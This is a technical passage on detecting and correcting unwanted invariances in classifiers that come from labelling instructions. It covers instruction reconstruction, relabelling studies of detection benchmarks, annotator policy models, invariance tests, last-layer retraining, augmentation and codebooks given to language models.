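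## How learned invariances are detected and traced to the instructions

When a classifier ignores a property that matters, or relies on one that doesn't, the labelling instructions are only one possible cause. An audit can narrow down the causes in four steps: read the instructions, measure the labels, test the model, and change the instructions to see whether the model changes. The last step takes by far the most work, and an earlier step may show that it is pointless. For example, if annotators never followed a rule about small mugs, training networks on their labels can't show what effect the rule would have had.

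### Recovering unpublished instructions

The auditor first lists the properties that vary in the inputs and notes what, if anything, the instructions tell annotators to do about each one. Often the team never published its instructions, so Chang and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct them from a labelled dataset.

The method uses a model such as CLIP to represent pictures and phrases as lists of numbers that a program can compare. It computes a list for every training image and for 165 patches of each image, so that small objects aren't lost in the background. A program then pairs a short description of a class with an example picture, adds their lists and searches the dataset for similar images. It keeps the pairs whose searches best retrieve images with the right label as the reconstructed instructions.

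For NuImages, a driving dataset, Chang and colleagues could compare the reconstructed instructions with the originals. Searches with the reconstructed version scored 12.9 points higher in mean average precision, a 0-to-100 measure of how highly a search ranks the right images. But this test favours the reconstruction, because the program chose its pairs for their success in this kind of search, whereas the originals were meant for human readers. People who compared the two versions preferred the reconstructed one 44% of the time. The best test would have annotators label a full dataset with each version, but Chang and colleagues considered that too expensive.

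The reconstructed instructions contain no negative examples, which limits their use in an audit. Pictures of motorbikes near and far suggest that annotators disregarded distance, but they can't reveal a rule against labelling motorbikes on posters. The reconstructed instructions also reflect what annotators did, which may differ from what the team asked for. If most annotators skipped distant motorbikes despite a rule to include them, the reconstruction would probably leave them out too. It would still help predict what a classifier will learn, but it wouldn't show whether the rule or the annotators were at fault.

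Another approach is to write new instructions, label the same images again and see where the two sets of labels differ. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* for COCO, PASCAL VOC and two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. The labels in these collections include a box around each object. The new instructions told annotators to mark every instance of a class and added, "If you are not sure, just annotate it." At least 11 people then judged the class of each object.

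Relabelling increased the number of labelled objects by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in PASCAL VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Most of the added objects were small or hard to identify. KITTI's original labels had no box for 22,710 objects, but only 961 of these were at least 40 pixels high and had a class that annotators largely agreed on. Whether an object had a box therefore depended heavily on its size and clarity. Some of the missing boxes were not mistakes, because KITTI's original labels mark some regions as "don't care" and the new annotators labelled the objects inside them too.

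Detectors trained on the original labels seem to have learned these conventions. Penquitt and colleagues compared detectors fine-tuned on each dataset with open-vocabulary detectors, which search for any class named in words. The scores below are average precision on KITTI, a measure that here also requires the boxes to fit.

| Detector | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Fine-tuned | 78.5 | 27.3 |
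| YOLOv8-L | Fine-tuned | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | Open-vocabulary | 19.9 | 24.4 |

The missing objects can explain only part of the drop. If RT-DETR-L had found the same objects as before and none of the added ones, a 60% increase in the number of objects would have cut its score from 78.5 to roughly 49. Some of the remaining drop may come from box placement, because about 7,000 of the original boxes fitted their objects poorly.

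### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

Annotators can read the same instructions and apply different rules. Asking them for their reasons takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues instead infer the rules from the labels. Their Annotator Policy Models predict whether a particular annotator will label a text safe or unsafe, using concepts a reader can inspect.

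To build the list of concepts, GPT-4o picked out safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot exchanges. Merging similar ones left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program marked about ten concepts as present in each text. Oesterling and colleagues fitted two simple models to each annotator's labels. One adds up a weight for each concept present and predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and a target, or if it mentions a drug" (an invented example). Both predict "safe" unless the concepts provide evidence of harm.

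Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. They summarise its accuracy as above 80%, but the figures for individual annotators ranged from 71% to 83% across two datasets. A model that usually predicts "safe" can also have high accuracy if most texts are safe. For individual annotators, the learned rules caught between 47% and 78% of the texts marked unsafe.

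In another test, Oesterling and colleagues created a known difference by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. When they compared the models fitted to each set, the concepts found only in the weapons-safe model concerned drugs, and those found only in the drugs-safe model concerned weapons. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that seemed responsible for the label. The fitted models and the annotators agreed on most of the edited texts, although GPT-4o sometimes added a disclaimer instead of removing the concepts.

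The method also found that some annotators had not followed a rule about what to ignore. In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations. Their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, so a harmless reply should have been rated safe even if the user's message was harmful. But the rules fitted to some annotators' ratings depended on what the user had written. A classifier trained on their labels could learn to react to the user's message, even though the instructions were clear. Other annotators marked a reply unsafe if it changed the subject without refusing, a case the instructions did not settle.

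These models can find only rules about concepts on the list. If an annotator penalises long replies but the list doesn't include length, the model may attribute the labels to whatever concepts tend to appear in long replies. The models also can't count a concept in a text's favour, so the method could easily miss an annotator's leniency towards polite threats.

### Checking whether a disregarded property predicts the label

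The labels can show whether a property the instructions say to ignore is still useful to a classifier. The simplest check compares how often each label occurs at different values of a single property. In the invented example below, the instructions say to label a mug whatever its size, and experienced reviewers have checked every photograph.

| Size of the main object | Photographs | Labelled "mug" | Contain a mug, according to reviewers |
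|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Small | 1,000 | 400 | 520 |

A program that outputs "mug" for every large object and "no mug" for every small one would match 60% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The 20-percentage-point difference between the rows is about nine times its standard error (the typical size of random variation), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

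The team needs the reviewers' column to see why size predicts the label. The small objects really are mugs less often, by 8 percentage points, because of how the team collected the photographs. The other 12 points of the difference come from annotators who missed or rejected small mugs, and changing the instructions could remove only this part.

Seeing the original labels can bias reviewers' answers, so they should judge the photographs without them. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO raised the share who chose it by an average of 16.8 percentage points, though a proposal had almost no effect in KITTI.

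Checking one property at a time also misses properties that matter only in combination. Suppose annotators accept red mugs on the left and blue mugs on the right but reject the reverse, and the collection contains equal numbers of all four. They accept half of the mugs of each colour and half of those on each side, so neither colour nor position alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. In very large datasets, by contrast, almost any property will have a statistically significant association with the label, so the size of the association is more informative than its significance.

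### Testing the model

A property can predict the label without affecting the classifier, so the next step is to test the model itself. The three basic measures (agreement of outputs, distance between representations and decodability) all need examples in which the property changes, and obtaining these examples is the main difficulty.

*Manitest* measures a classifier's invariance by transforming an image until the classifier's answer changes. It uses a grid of transformations that comb`shifts` in steps of half a pixel, rotations in steps of 9 degrees and changes of scale in steps of 0.1. Starting from the unaltered image, it tries the transformations in order of their distance from that image and stops at the first one that changes the answer. The classifier's score is the average distance at which this happens over many images.

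The distance between an original image and its transformed version is the sum of the small differences between successive images along the way. Comparing only the first and last images would be misleading, because once a digit no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further hardly changes the pixel-by-pixel difference. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a system with fixed filters had similar error rates (0.7% and 0.8%), but the system with fixed filters tolerated larger shifts, with a score of 2.1 compared with 1.7 for the network.

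*Manitest* counts any change of answer as a lack of invariance, even a correct one, such as reading an upside-down 6 as a 9. The search also becomes much slower with each additional kind of transformation. It is practical for simple geometric changes to the whole picture, but it can't test for changes such as moving a mug across a table or turning a photograph into a drawing.

The translation-sensitivity maps that Kauderer-Abrams used show direction as well as distance. Each map has a cell for every combination of horizontal and vertical shifts of up to ten pixels, and its colour shows how much the network's output changed. The maps can therefore reveal that a network tolerates shifts to the left but not to the right, which an average would hide. The shifted training digits had also moved by up to ten pixels, so the maps can't show whether networks trained on them would tolerate a shift of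 15.

*PUG* (2023) tested classifiers on backgrounds and sizes outside their training range. It used computer-generated images that combine 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, three sizes and four textures, so one property can change while the rest of the scene stays the same. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified 80% of images with the other 14, but accuracy was much lower after training on only 30 backgrounds. Networks trained on medium-sized animals did well on small and large ones, but networks trained only on small animals did worse on the larger sizes. Accuracy on the training images was above 99% in every case.

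No animal's label in these experiments depended on background or size. The failures occurred because the training data covered a limited range, and an auditor who tested only unfamiliar backgrounds might wrongly blame the labelling rule. Auditors should therefore report results inside and outside the training range separately. Even inside that range, a network trained on photographs may react to the artificial look of the test images as well as to the property being tested.

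Annotated photographs avoid the artificial look but offer less control. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical ones from its class and choose which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background or texture. The *error ratio* for a factor is a model's error rate on photographs that differ in that factor divided by its overall error rate. One vision transformer was wrong on 16% of all photographs and had an error ratio slightly above 2 for texture, so it misclassified about a third of the photographs with unusual textures.

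An error ratio can rise even if the model gets no worse at handling the factor. If errors on unusual poses stay at 20% while overall errors fall from 25% to 24%, the ratio for pose rises from 0.80 to 0.83. Some ratios are also based on few photographs. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept only the main factor for each photograph, that factor was texture in 283 photographs and an object blocking the view in 80. They also found that ImageNet's original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models were least accurate, so some apparent model errors may be labelling errors.

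ImageNet-X can't isolate an object's position, because its "pose" factor also covers where the object is in the frame. A high error ratio also doesn't show that a model is sensitive to the factor itself, because photographs with an unusual texture may also show a rare breed in poor light, and there is no version of the same photograph with only the texture changed.

All these tests check a property that someone thought of, but synthetic inputs that a model treats as identical can reveal properties nobody had considered. The auditor chooses a photograph of a mug, then adjusts the pixels of a different picture or random noise until the network's final activations match those for the mug. If people see no mug in the result, the network has ignored something they use to recognise one, which is evidence of excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues made such pictures by combining parts of two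 images' representations.

The images don't identify the ignored property, so the auditor has to work it out by comparing them. The search may also produce images unlike any the classifier will be used on. Restricting the changes to one part of the image, such as the mug's handle, makes the result easier to interpret, but the auditor again has to choose what to test.

### Changing the rule and retraining

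A team can test whether the instructions caused an invariance by keeping the examples fixed, relabelling them under an altered rule and training new networks. For the training stage, it can follow Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' study of augmentation, in which they trained ResNet-50 many times with the same settings and order of examples, varying only the strength of the augmentation and the random seed that sets the network's starting point. Random colour changes made the networks more robust to colour but raised the error ratio for pose. So a team that changes a rule about one property should test other properties too.

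Suppose the mug team's original instructions don't mention size, and the altered version adds "label every mug you can recognise, however small". The team randomly divides its annotators into eight groups and gives each version to four groups. Every group labels the same photographs. The team then trains five networks on each group's labels, using the same five random seeds for every group, which makes 40 networks.

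Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of their five language models disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts, so each version of the instructions needs several groups. The extra seeds show how much training varies, but they don't provide more evidence about annotators. If the new rule had no effect, the four groups that used it would have a 1 in 70 chance of producing the four highest averages. With only two groups per version, the chance that the new rule's groups produced the two highest averages would be 1 in 6, however many networks the team trained.

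The test set contains pairs of edited pictures showing the same mug at two sizes on the same table, with both sizes inside the training range. It also contains pictures of bowls, to check whether the networks have simply become more likely to answer "mug". The table gives four possible outcomes, with invented numbers. Each cell shows the average under the original instructions, then the average under the altered ones.

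| Outcome | Small mugs labelled "mug" by annotators | Mug pairs given the same answer | Bowls called "mug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitivity to size | 77% → 96% | 72% → 85% | 3% → 3% |
| New labels, same behaviour | 77% → 96% | 72% → 73% | 3% → 3% |
| Readier to answer "mug" | 77% → 96% | 72% → 85% | 3% → 15% |
| Rule not followed | 77% → 78% | 72% → 72% | 3% → 3% |

Suppose the averages for groups with the same instructions differ by at most 3 percentage points. If agreement on the mug pairs rises from 72% to 85% under the new rule and the bowl results don't change, the rule has probably made the networks less sensitive to size. The team should then check pairs in which only the mug's colour changes. If agreement rises just as much for those pairs, the new labels may have improved mug recognition in general rather than specifically changing how the networks treat size.

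If agreement rises only to 73% after the labels change, the new labels had little effect on how the networks treat size. The photographs may contain too few small mugs, or pretraining or cropping may matter more. The team could test this by changing one of these while keeping the labels fixed.

If the networks also start labelling more bowls "mug", higher agreement is weak evidence of invariance, because the networks may only have lowered their cutoff for "mug", much as in the skirt example. Comparing the probabilities they assign to "mug" at the two sizes would help distinguish a lower cutoff from a loss of sensitivity to size.

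If the annotators' labels barely change, the experiment can't show how labels affect invariance, only that this wording had little effect on the annotators. If size is on the list of concepts, policy models fitted to individual annotators might then show whether everyone overlooked the rule or a few people rejected every small mug.

A cheaper version could use existing data. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the training images of KITTI and PASCAL VOC, so a team could train the same detector once on the old labels and once on the new, then compare its sensitivity to size. But the new labels also differ in how annotators treated doubtful objects and "don't care" regions, so this comparison couldn't isolate the effect of a single rule.

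## How unwanted invariances are corrected

A classifier may ignore a property it should use. For example, it may label a cup without a handle as a mug when the instructions require a handle, in which case it has to learn to distinguish cups with handles from cups without them. It may also use a property it should ignore, such as a mug's position in the frame, and then it has to learn to disregard that property. A classifier that recognises mugs by their red colour rather than by their handles has both faults, so it may need more than one remedy.

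### Rewriting the rule and relabelling

If the instructions never mentioned handles, the labels don't train the classifier to detect them. The team can add a rule about handles and relabel the photographs. The new rule can only remove "mug" labels, so annotators need to check only the photographs that already have one.

When Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, they replaced the original question about a single class with a list of up to eight candidate labels proposed by six networks. If all the networks agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it and skipped the photograph. They divided the remaining 24,889 photographs into 37,988 tasks. Five people did each task, for a total of almost 190,000 responses.

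This shortcut is better for finding mistakes than for applying a new rule. Networks trained on labels assigned without regard to handles will probably all classify a handleless cup as a mug, so their agreement is no evidence that the old label satisfies the new rule.

Relabelling a training set costs more because it is usually much larger. Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Neglected Free Lunch*, repeated the labelling of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs with one worker per photograph, which cost $24,000. Using ten workers per photograph, as ImageNet's creators did, would have cost $240,000.

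Beyer and colleagues used a cheaper method to filter the training photographs. They divided the photographs into ten parts, trained a large network on nine and used it to predict the labels of the tenth, repeating this for each part. They then discarded the photographs whose labels didn't match the predictions, about 10%. They also changed the loss function to treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a network could assign several labels to one photograph.

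With both changes and ten times the usual amount of training, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original validation labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on the new ones. With both changes but the usual amount of training, it reached only 76.6% and 83.1%. Filtering can't add a distinction that the filtering network doesn't make, so it wouldn't solve the problem with handles. It might make a colour shortcut worse by discarding the few blue mugs that the network failed to recognise.

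### Adding a second label

Sometimes the original label is correct but leaves out a property the team needs later. If the team wants to know where each mug is, it can keep the label "mug" and train the network to predict the mug's position as well. Let f be the part of the network that extracts features, g the layer that predicts the class y, and h a new layer that predicts the position z. Training then minimises

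L(g(f(x)), y) + λ·d(h(f(x)), z),

where L is the usual loss, d measures the error in the predicted position, and λ determines how much that error counts. Both predictions use the same features, so f has to keep information about position, but g can still ignore it.

Han and colleagues repeated ImageNet's labelling and obtained z from recordings of the annotators' clicks. Annotators select photographs by clicking on them, and they tend to click on the object they are looking for. Where the researchers could check a click against a box drawn around the object, it fell inside the box 82.9% of the time.

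Adding the clicks raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B, from 81.6% to 82.5%, but ResNet-50's only from 77.4% to 77.5%. Han and colleagues also tested the networks on artificial pictures that place objects at different locations on new backgrounds. ResNet-50's accuracy on these rose from 31.9% to 33.5%. When they trained it to predict random points instead of clicks, as a control, it scored 31.5%, so the gain probably came from the information the clicks gave about the objects' positions.

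Some of the benefit may come from having any second task. On COCO, ResNet-50's mean average precision was 73.0 without a second task, 73.6 with random points and 74.2 with real locations, so random points produced half of the gain.

The clicks cost nothing extra only if the team records them during the original labelling. ImageNet's creators hadn't done so, and Han and colleagues had to pay for another round of annotation. Clicks also record only a rough location, so annotators would still have to label properties such as verb tense or the presence of a handle.

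### Retraining only the last layer

A network may represent a property even if its answer depends mostly on another one. If so, the team may be able to correct the answer by retraining only the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace the last layer of a trained network and keep the other layers fixed. They train the new layer on a small set of examples in which the misleading property no longer predicts the label.

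One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. When the researchers replaced the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, its lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most pictures.

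The method works because the original network has already learned features of the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Hermann and Lampinen found that a property could become harder to read from a network when an easier one predicted the same label. Pretraining may explain part of the difference between this finding and the Waterbirds results, since the Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet. But Kirichenko and colleagues found results similar to those for Waterbirds in networks that had not been pretrained. Their images had an easy digit at the top and a harder picture below, which determined the label. Even when the digit also predicted every training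 label, a new last layer could usually recover the lower picture. This was difficult only when that picture was a photograph of a car or truck, and the problem largely disappeared when the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images.

Retraining the last layer did less to reduce reliance on texture. When an object had the shape of one class and the texture of another, ResNet-50's answer matched the shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer trained on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised the shape figure to 81.4%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.3%.

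Later work suggests that the retraining examples matter more than the retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the share of rare combinations of class and property in the original training set and in the retraining set. Replacing the last layer helped substantially only when rare combinations were better represented in the retraining set. So a team correcting a classifier needs to know which property is misleading it, and either label that property in the retraining set or find an indirect way to give the rare cases more weight.

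Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers therefore pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing combination for retraining and testing.

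| Test images | Accuracy, original last layer | Accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues conclude that retraining reduced the network's reliance on patches without removing it. Some units that the new layer used responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A last layer can change such a unit's weight, but it can't separate the unit's two signals.

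Accuracy on malignant lesions may also have improved simply because the new layer labelled more images malignant, which is the same kind of change in cutoff as in the skirt example. The original training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, while the retraining set had equal numbers. On images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original network also did no worse on malignant lesions with pasted patches than on those without, so pasted patches may not have affected it the way real ones did.

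### Wider coverage and paired examples

When a classifier depends on a property that the instructions tell annotators to ignore, the labels may already be correct, so relabelling may not help and the training set may need more variety. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds that followed the same labelling rule. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched 95% of the time and 91.9% when it matched half the time. In a real project, the team would have to find or photograph the missing combinations, which may be rare.

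Paired examples add variety in a more controlled way. The two inputs in each pair differ in only one property, such as the same mug at the left and at the right of the same table. If the property should not matter, both inputs get the same label, and the team can also penalise any difference between the network's responses to them, as Islam and colleagues did with two crops of each image.

Pairs of images can also teach the network a distinction it has been ignoring. The team could take a photograph of a mug, edit out the handle and label only the original as a mug. Since the rest of the picture is the same, colour and background can't explain the different labels. But the editing may leave visible traces, and if only the negative examples are edited, the network could learn to detect those traces instead of handles. Editing an unimportant detail in the positive examples would make this less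 likely.

Data augmentation produces similar pairs automatically, but it can introduce a false rule. Suppose the training program flips a brain scan labelled "tumour on the left" without changing the label. The tumour is now on the right, so the label is wrong. If the program flips half of the scans and both sides are equally common, a tumour on the left of a training image is equally likely to be labelled "left" or "right". The healthy parts of the brain are nearly symmetrical and give few clues to whether a scan was flipped, so the classifier can do little better than guess the side.

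The flip is safe if the label is only "tumour". If the label includes the side, the program has to change the label along with the image. For a transformation t of the image, it needs a corresponding change τ of the label, so that

y(t(x)) = τ(y(x)).

Here τ swaps "left" and "right". A property is disregarded in the special case where τ leaves every label unchanged. The team should therefore check every augmentation against its labelling instructions, particularly when it copies augmentation settings from a project with different labels.

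### Carrying variation from large classes to small ones

A programmer can write code to flip an image, but not to show a traffic sign in every kind of weather, so Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to learn such variation from the data. This generative network takes an image and produces altered versions of it, for instance with different lighting or backgrounds. The researchers didn't give it the image's class, so that changes learned mainly from large classes could also apply to small ones. They then trained the classifier on the altered images with their original labels.

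In a collection of German traffic signs, the largest class had 1,907 training images and the smallest had five. Adding the generated images to the best existing method for unbalanced data raised average accuracy across classes from 77.3% to 81.4%. In experiments with Japanese characters, the method also made classifiers less sensitive to background brightness and stroke thickness, particularly for small classes. But it could make them more sensitive for the largest classes, which already had plenty of real variation and gained little from imperfect copies.

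Zhou and colleagues therefore altered only images from classes below a size limit. For the traffic signs, the limit raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.2% with the ordinary loss function.

The method did not improve results on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more powerful generative network may be needed to vary the pictures without losing what identifies the species. If the network changes a bird's markings along with the lighting, the original label may be wrong, and the classifier again learns a false rule. A standard set of hand-written augmentations also did better than the method on CIFAR-100 in some comparisons (45.5% against 42.7% with the ordinary loss function), without training a second network.

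### Combining datasets with different rules

A team may try to widen coverage by combining several datasets, but the datasets' labelling rules may conflict. Cityscapes, a driving dataset, has separate labels for a cyclist and a bicycle. Waymo and nuImages, two other driving datasets, treat them as one object but assign it to different classes. Waymo's "vehicle" class also covers five Cityscapes classes and nine nuImages classes. A detector trained on the combined labels would have to distinguish cars from lorries in some photographs and treat them as the same in others.

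In *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) convert all the labels to the rules of one target dataset. They first train a detector on each dataset and use it to label the photographs in the others. A Waymo photograph might then have one human-drawn box around a cyclist and bicycle, and two boxes predicted by the Cityscapes detector. Another model learns from these overlapping boxes how the datasets' rules correspond, and produces new labels that follow the target's. The final detector trains on photographs from all the datasets.

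The table compares the average precision of this method, training on the target dataset alone, and pseudo-labelling, in which a detector trained on the target dataset labels the other photographs without using their human labels.

| Target dataset | Combined with | Target alone | Pseudo-labelling | Label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | nuImages, Waymo | 55.2 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| nuImages | Cityscapes, Waymo | 39.2 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
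| Waymo | Cityscapes, nuImages | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Cityscapes | ACDC, BDD100K, SHIFT | 55.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 |

Kennerley and colleagues report headline gains of 4.2 points for datasets with different classes and 4.8 points for small datasets combined with large ones. The 4.8 points match the last row, where the comparison is with a detector trained only on Cityscapes, although the abstract describes it as a comparison with semi-supervised methods. The gain over pseudo-labelling in that row is 1.5 points. For datasets with different classes, none of the published differences is exactly 4.2 points, and the closest is 4.4, for Cityscapes.

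The comparison with pseudo-labelling is more informative about labelling rules, because both methods use the additional photographs. In the first three rows, label transfer scores 0.9 to 2.7 points higher. This suggests that the other datasets' human labels are useful even when they follow different rules. But the experiments measured detection accuracy, not which properties the detectors ignored.

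The method also can't combine the target's classes with new ones. If a team chooses Waymo as the target, the converted labels will use the single class "vehicle", even where the original labels distinguished cars from lorries. A team that may need such a distinction later should therefore keep the original labels too.

### Giving the model the rule as an input

All these remedies build one fixed rule into the model. When users need different rules, the model can take the rule as a second input, and which properties it ignores can then depend on that rule. For example, a speech recogniser given a rule for cleaned transcripts should produce the same text whether or not the speaker says "um", but it should include the "um" when given a rule for word-for-word transcripts. The recogniser must therefore keep information about fillers internally, even if it often leaves them out of the transcript.

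The style tokens that Wagner and colleagues added to Whisper work in this way. To learn what such a setting means, a recogniser needs training examples in which the setting changes the correct output. If all the lectures had cleaned transcripts and all the interviews had word-for-word ones, the recogniser could learn to choose the style from the kind of recording and ignore the setting. Transcribing the same recordings in both styles would prevent this but require twice as many transcripts.

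Large language models can take a much more detailed rule as input, such as a codebook, in which social scientists define categories and explain how to decide between them. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) points out that a language model could apply a codebook without anyone training a separate model for each set of categories. If the model follows the codebook, a team could correct an unwanted invariance by editing a sentence in it.

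In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Li (2026) tested whether models follow a codebook's definitions, using three codebooks for political writing. Li reassigned the definitions to conflict with the labels' original meanings. To give an invented example, a codebook might define "threat" as an offer of help and "promise" as a warning of harm. A model that follows the definitions should label a warning "promise", while one that relies on the familiar meanings will label it "threat". The models rarely followed the reassigned definitions. Fine-tuning strengthened their reliance on the original meanings and did not reliably make them follow the definitions more closely.

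Defining a promise as a warning of harm is a severe test, because a person who read that definition might also assume the codebook contained a mistake. Models may be more likely to follow a rule that only narrows a familiar category, such as counting only military threats. But when a definition agrees with the usual meaning of its label, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the definition or the label. The team may not discover that the model has been ignoring the definition until they change it.

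The text of a codebook affects the results. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that language models labelled texts better with codebooks revised by other language models, using targeted advice from experts, than with one that experts had spent months revising. However, a codebook that works well for models may be harder for people to use. If the team keeps separate versions for people and models, it has to make sure both contain the same rule.

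Even when labels improve overall, the model may not be following each rule in the codebook. Before relying on an edited rule, the team can have the model label the same texts under the old and new versions and check whether the right labels change. The team could also replace familiar category names with neutral ones such as "category A", so that the model has to depend more on the definitions. Li cites earlier work in which such replacements substantially changed performance, so the team would need to check that the neutral names didn't make the labels worse.
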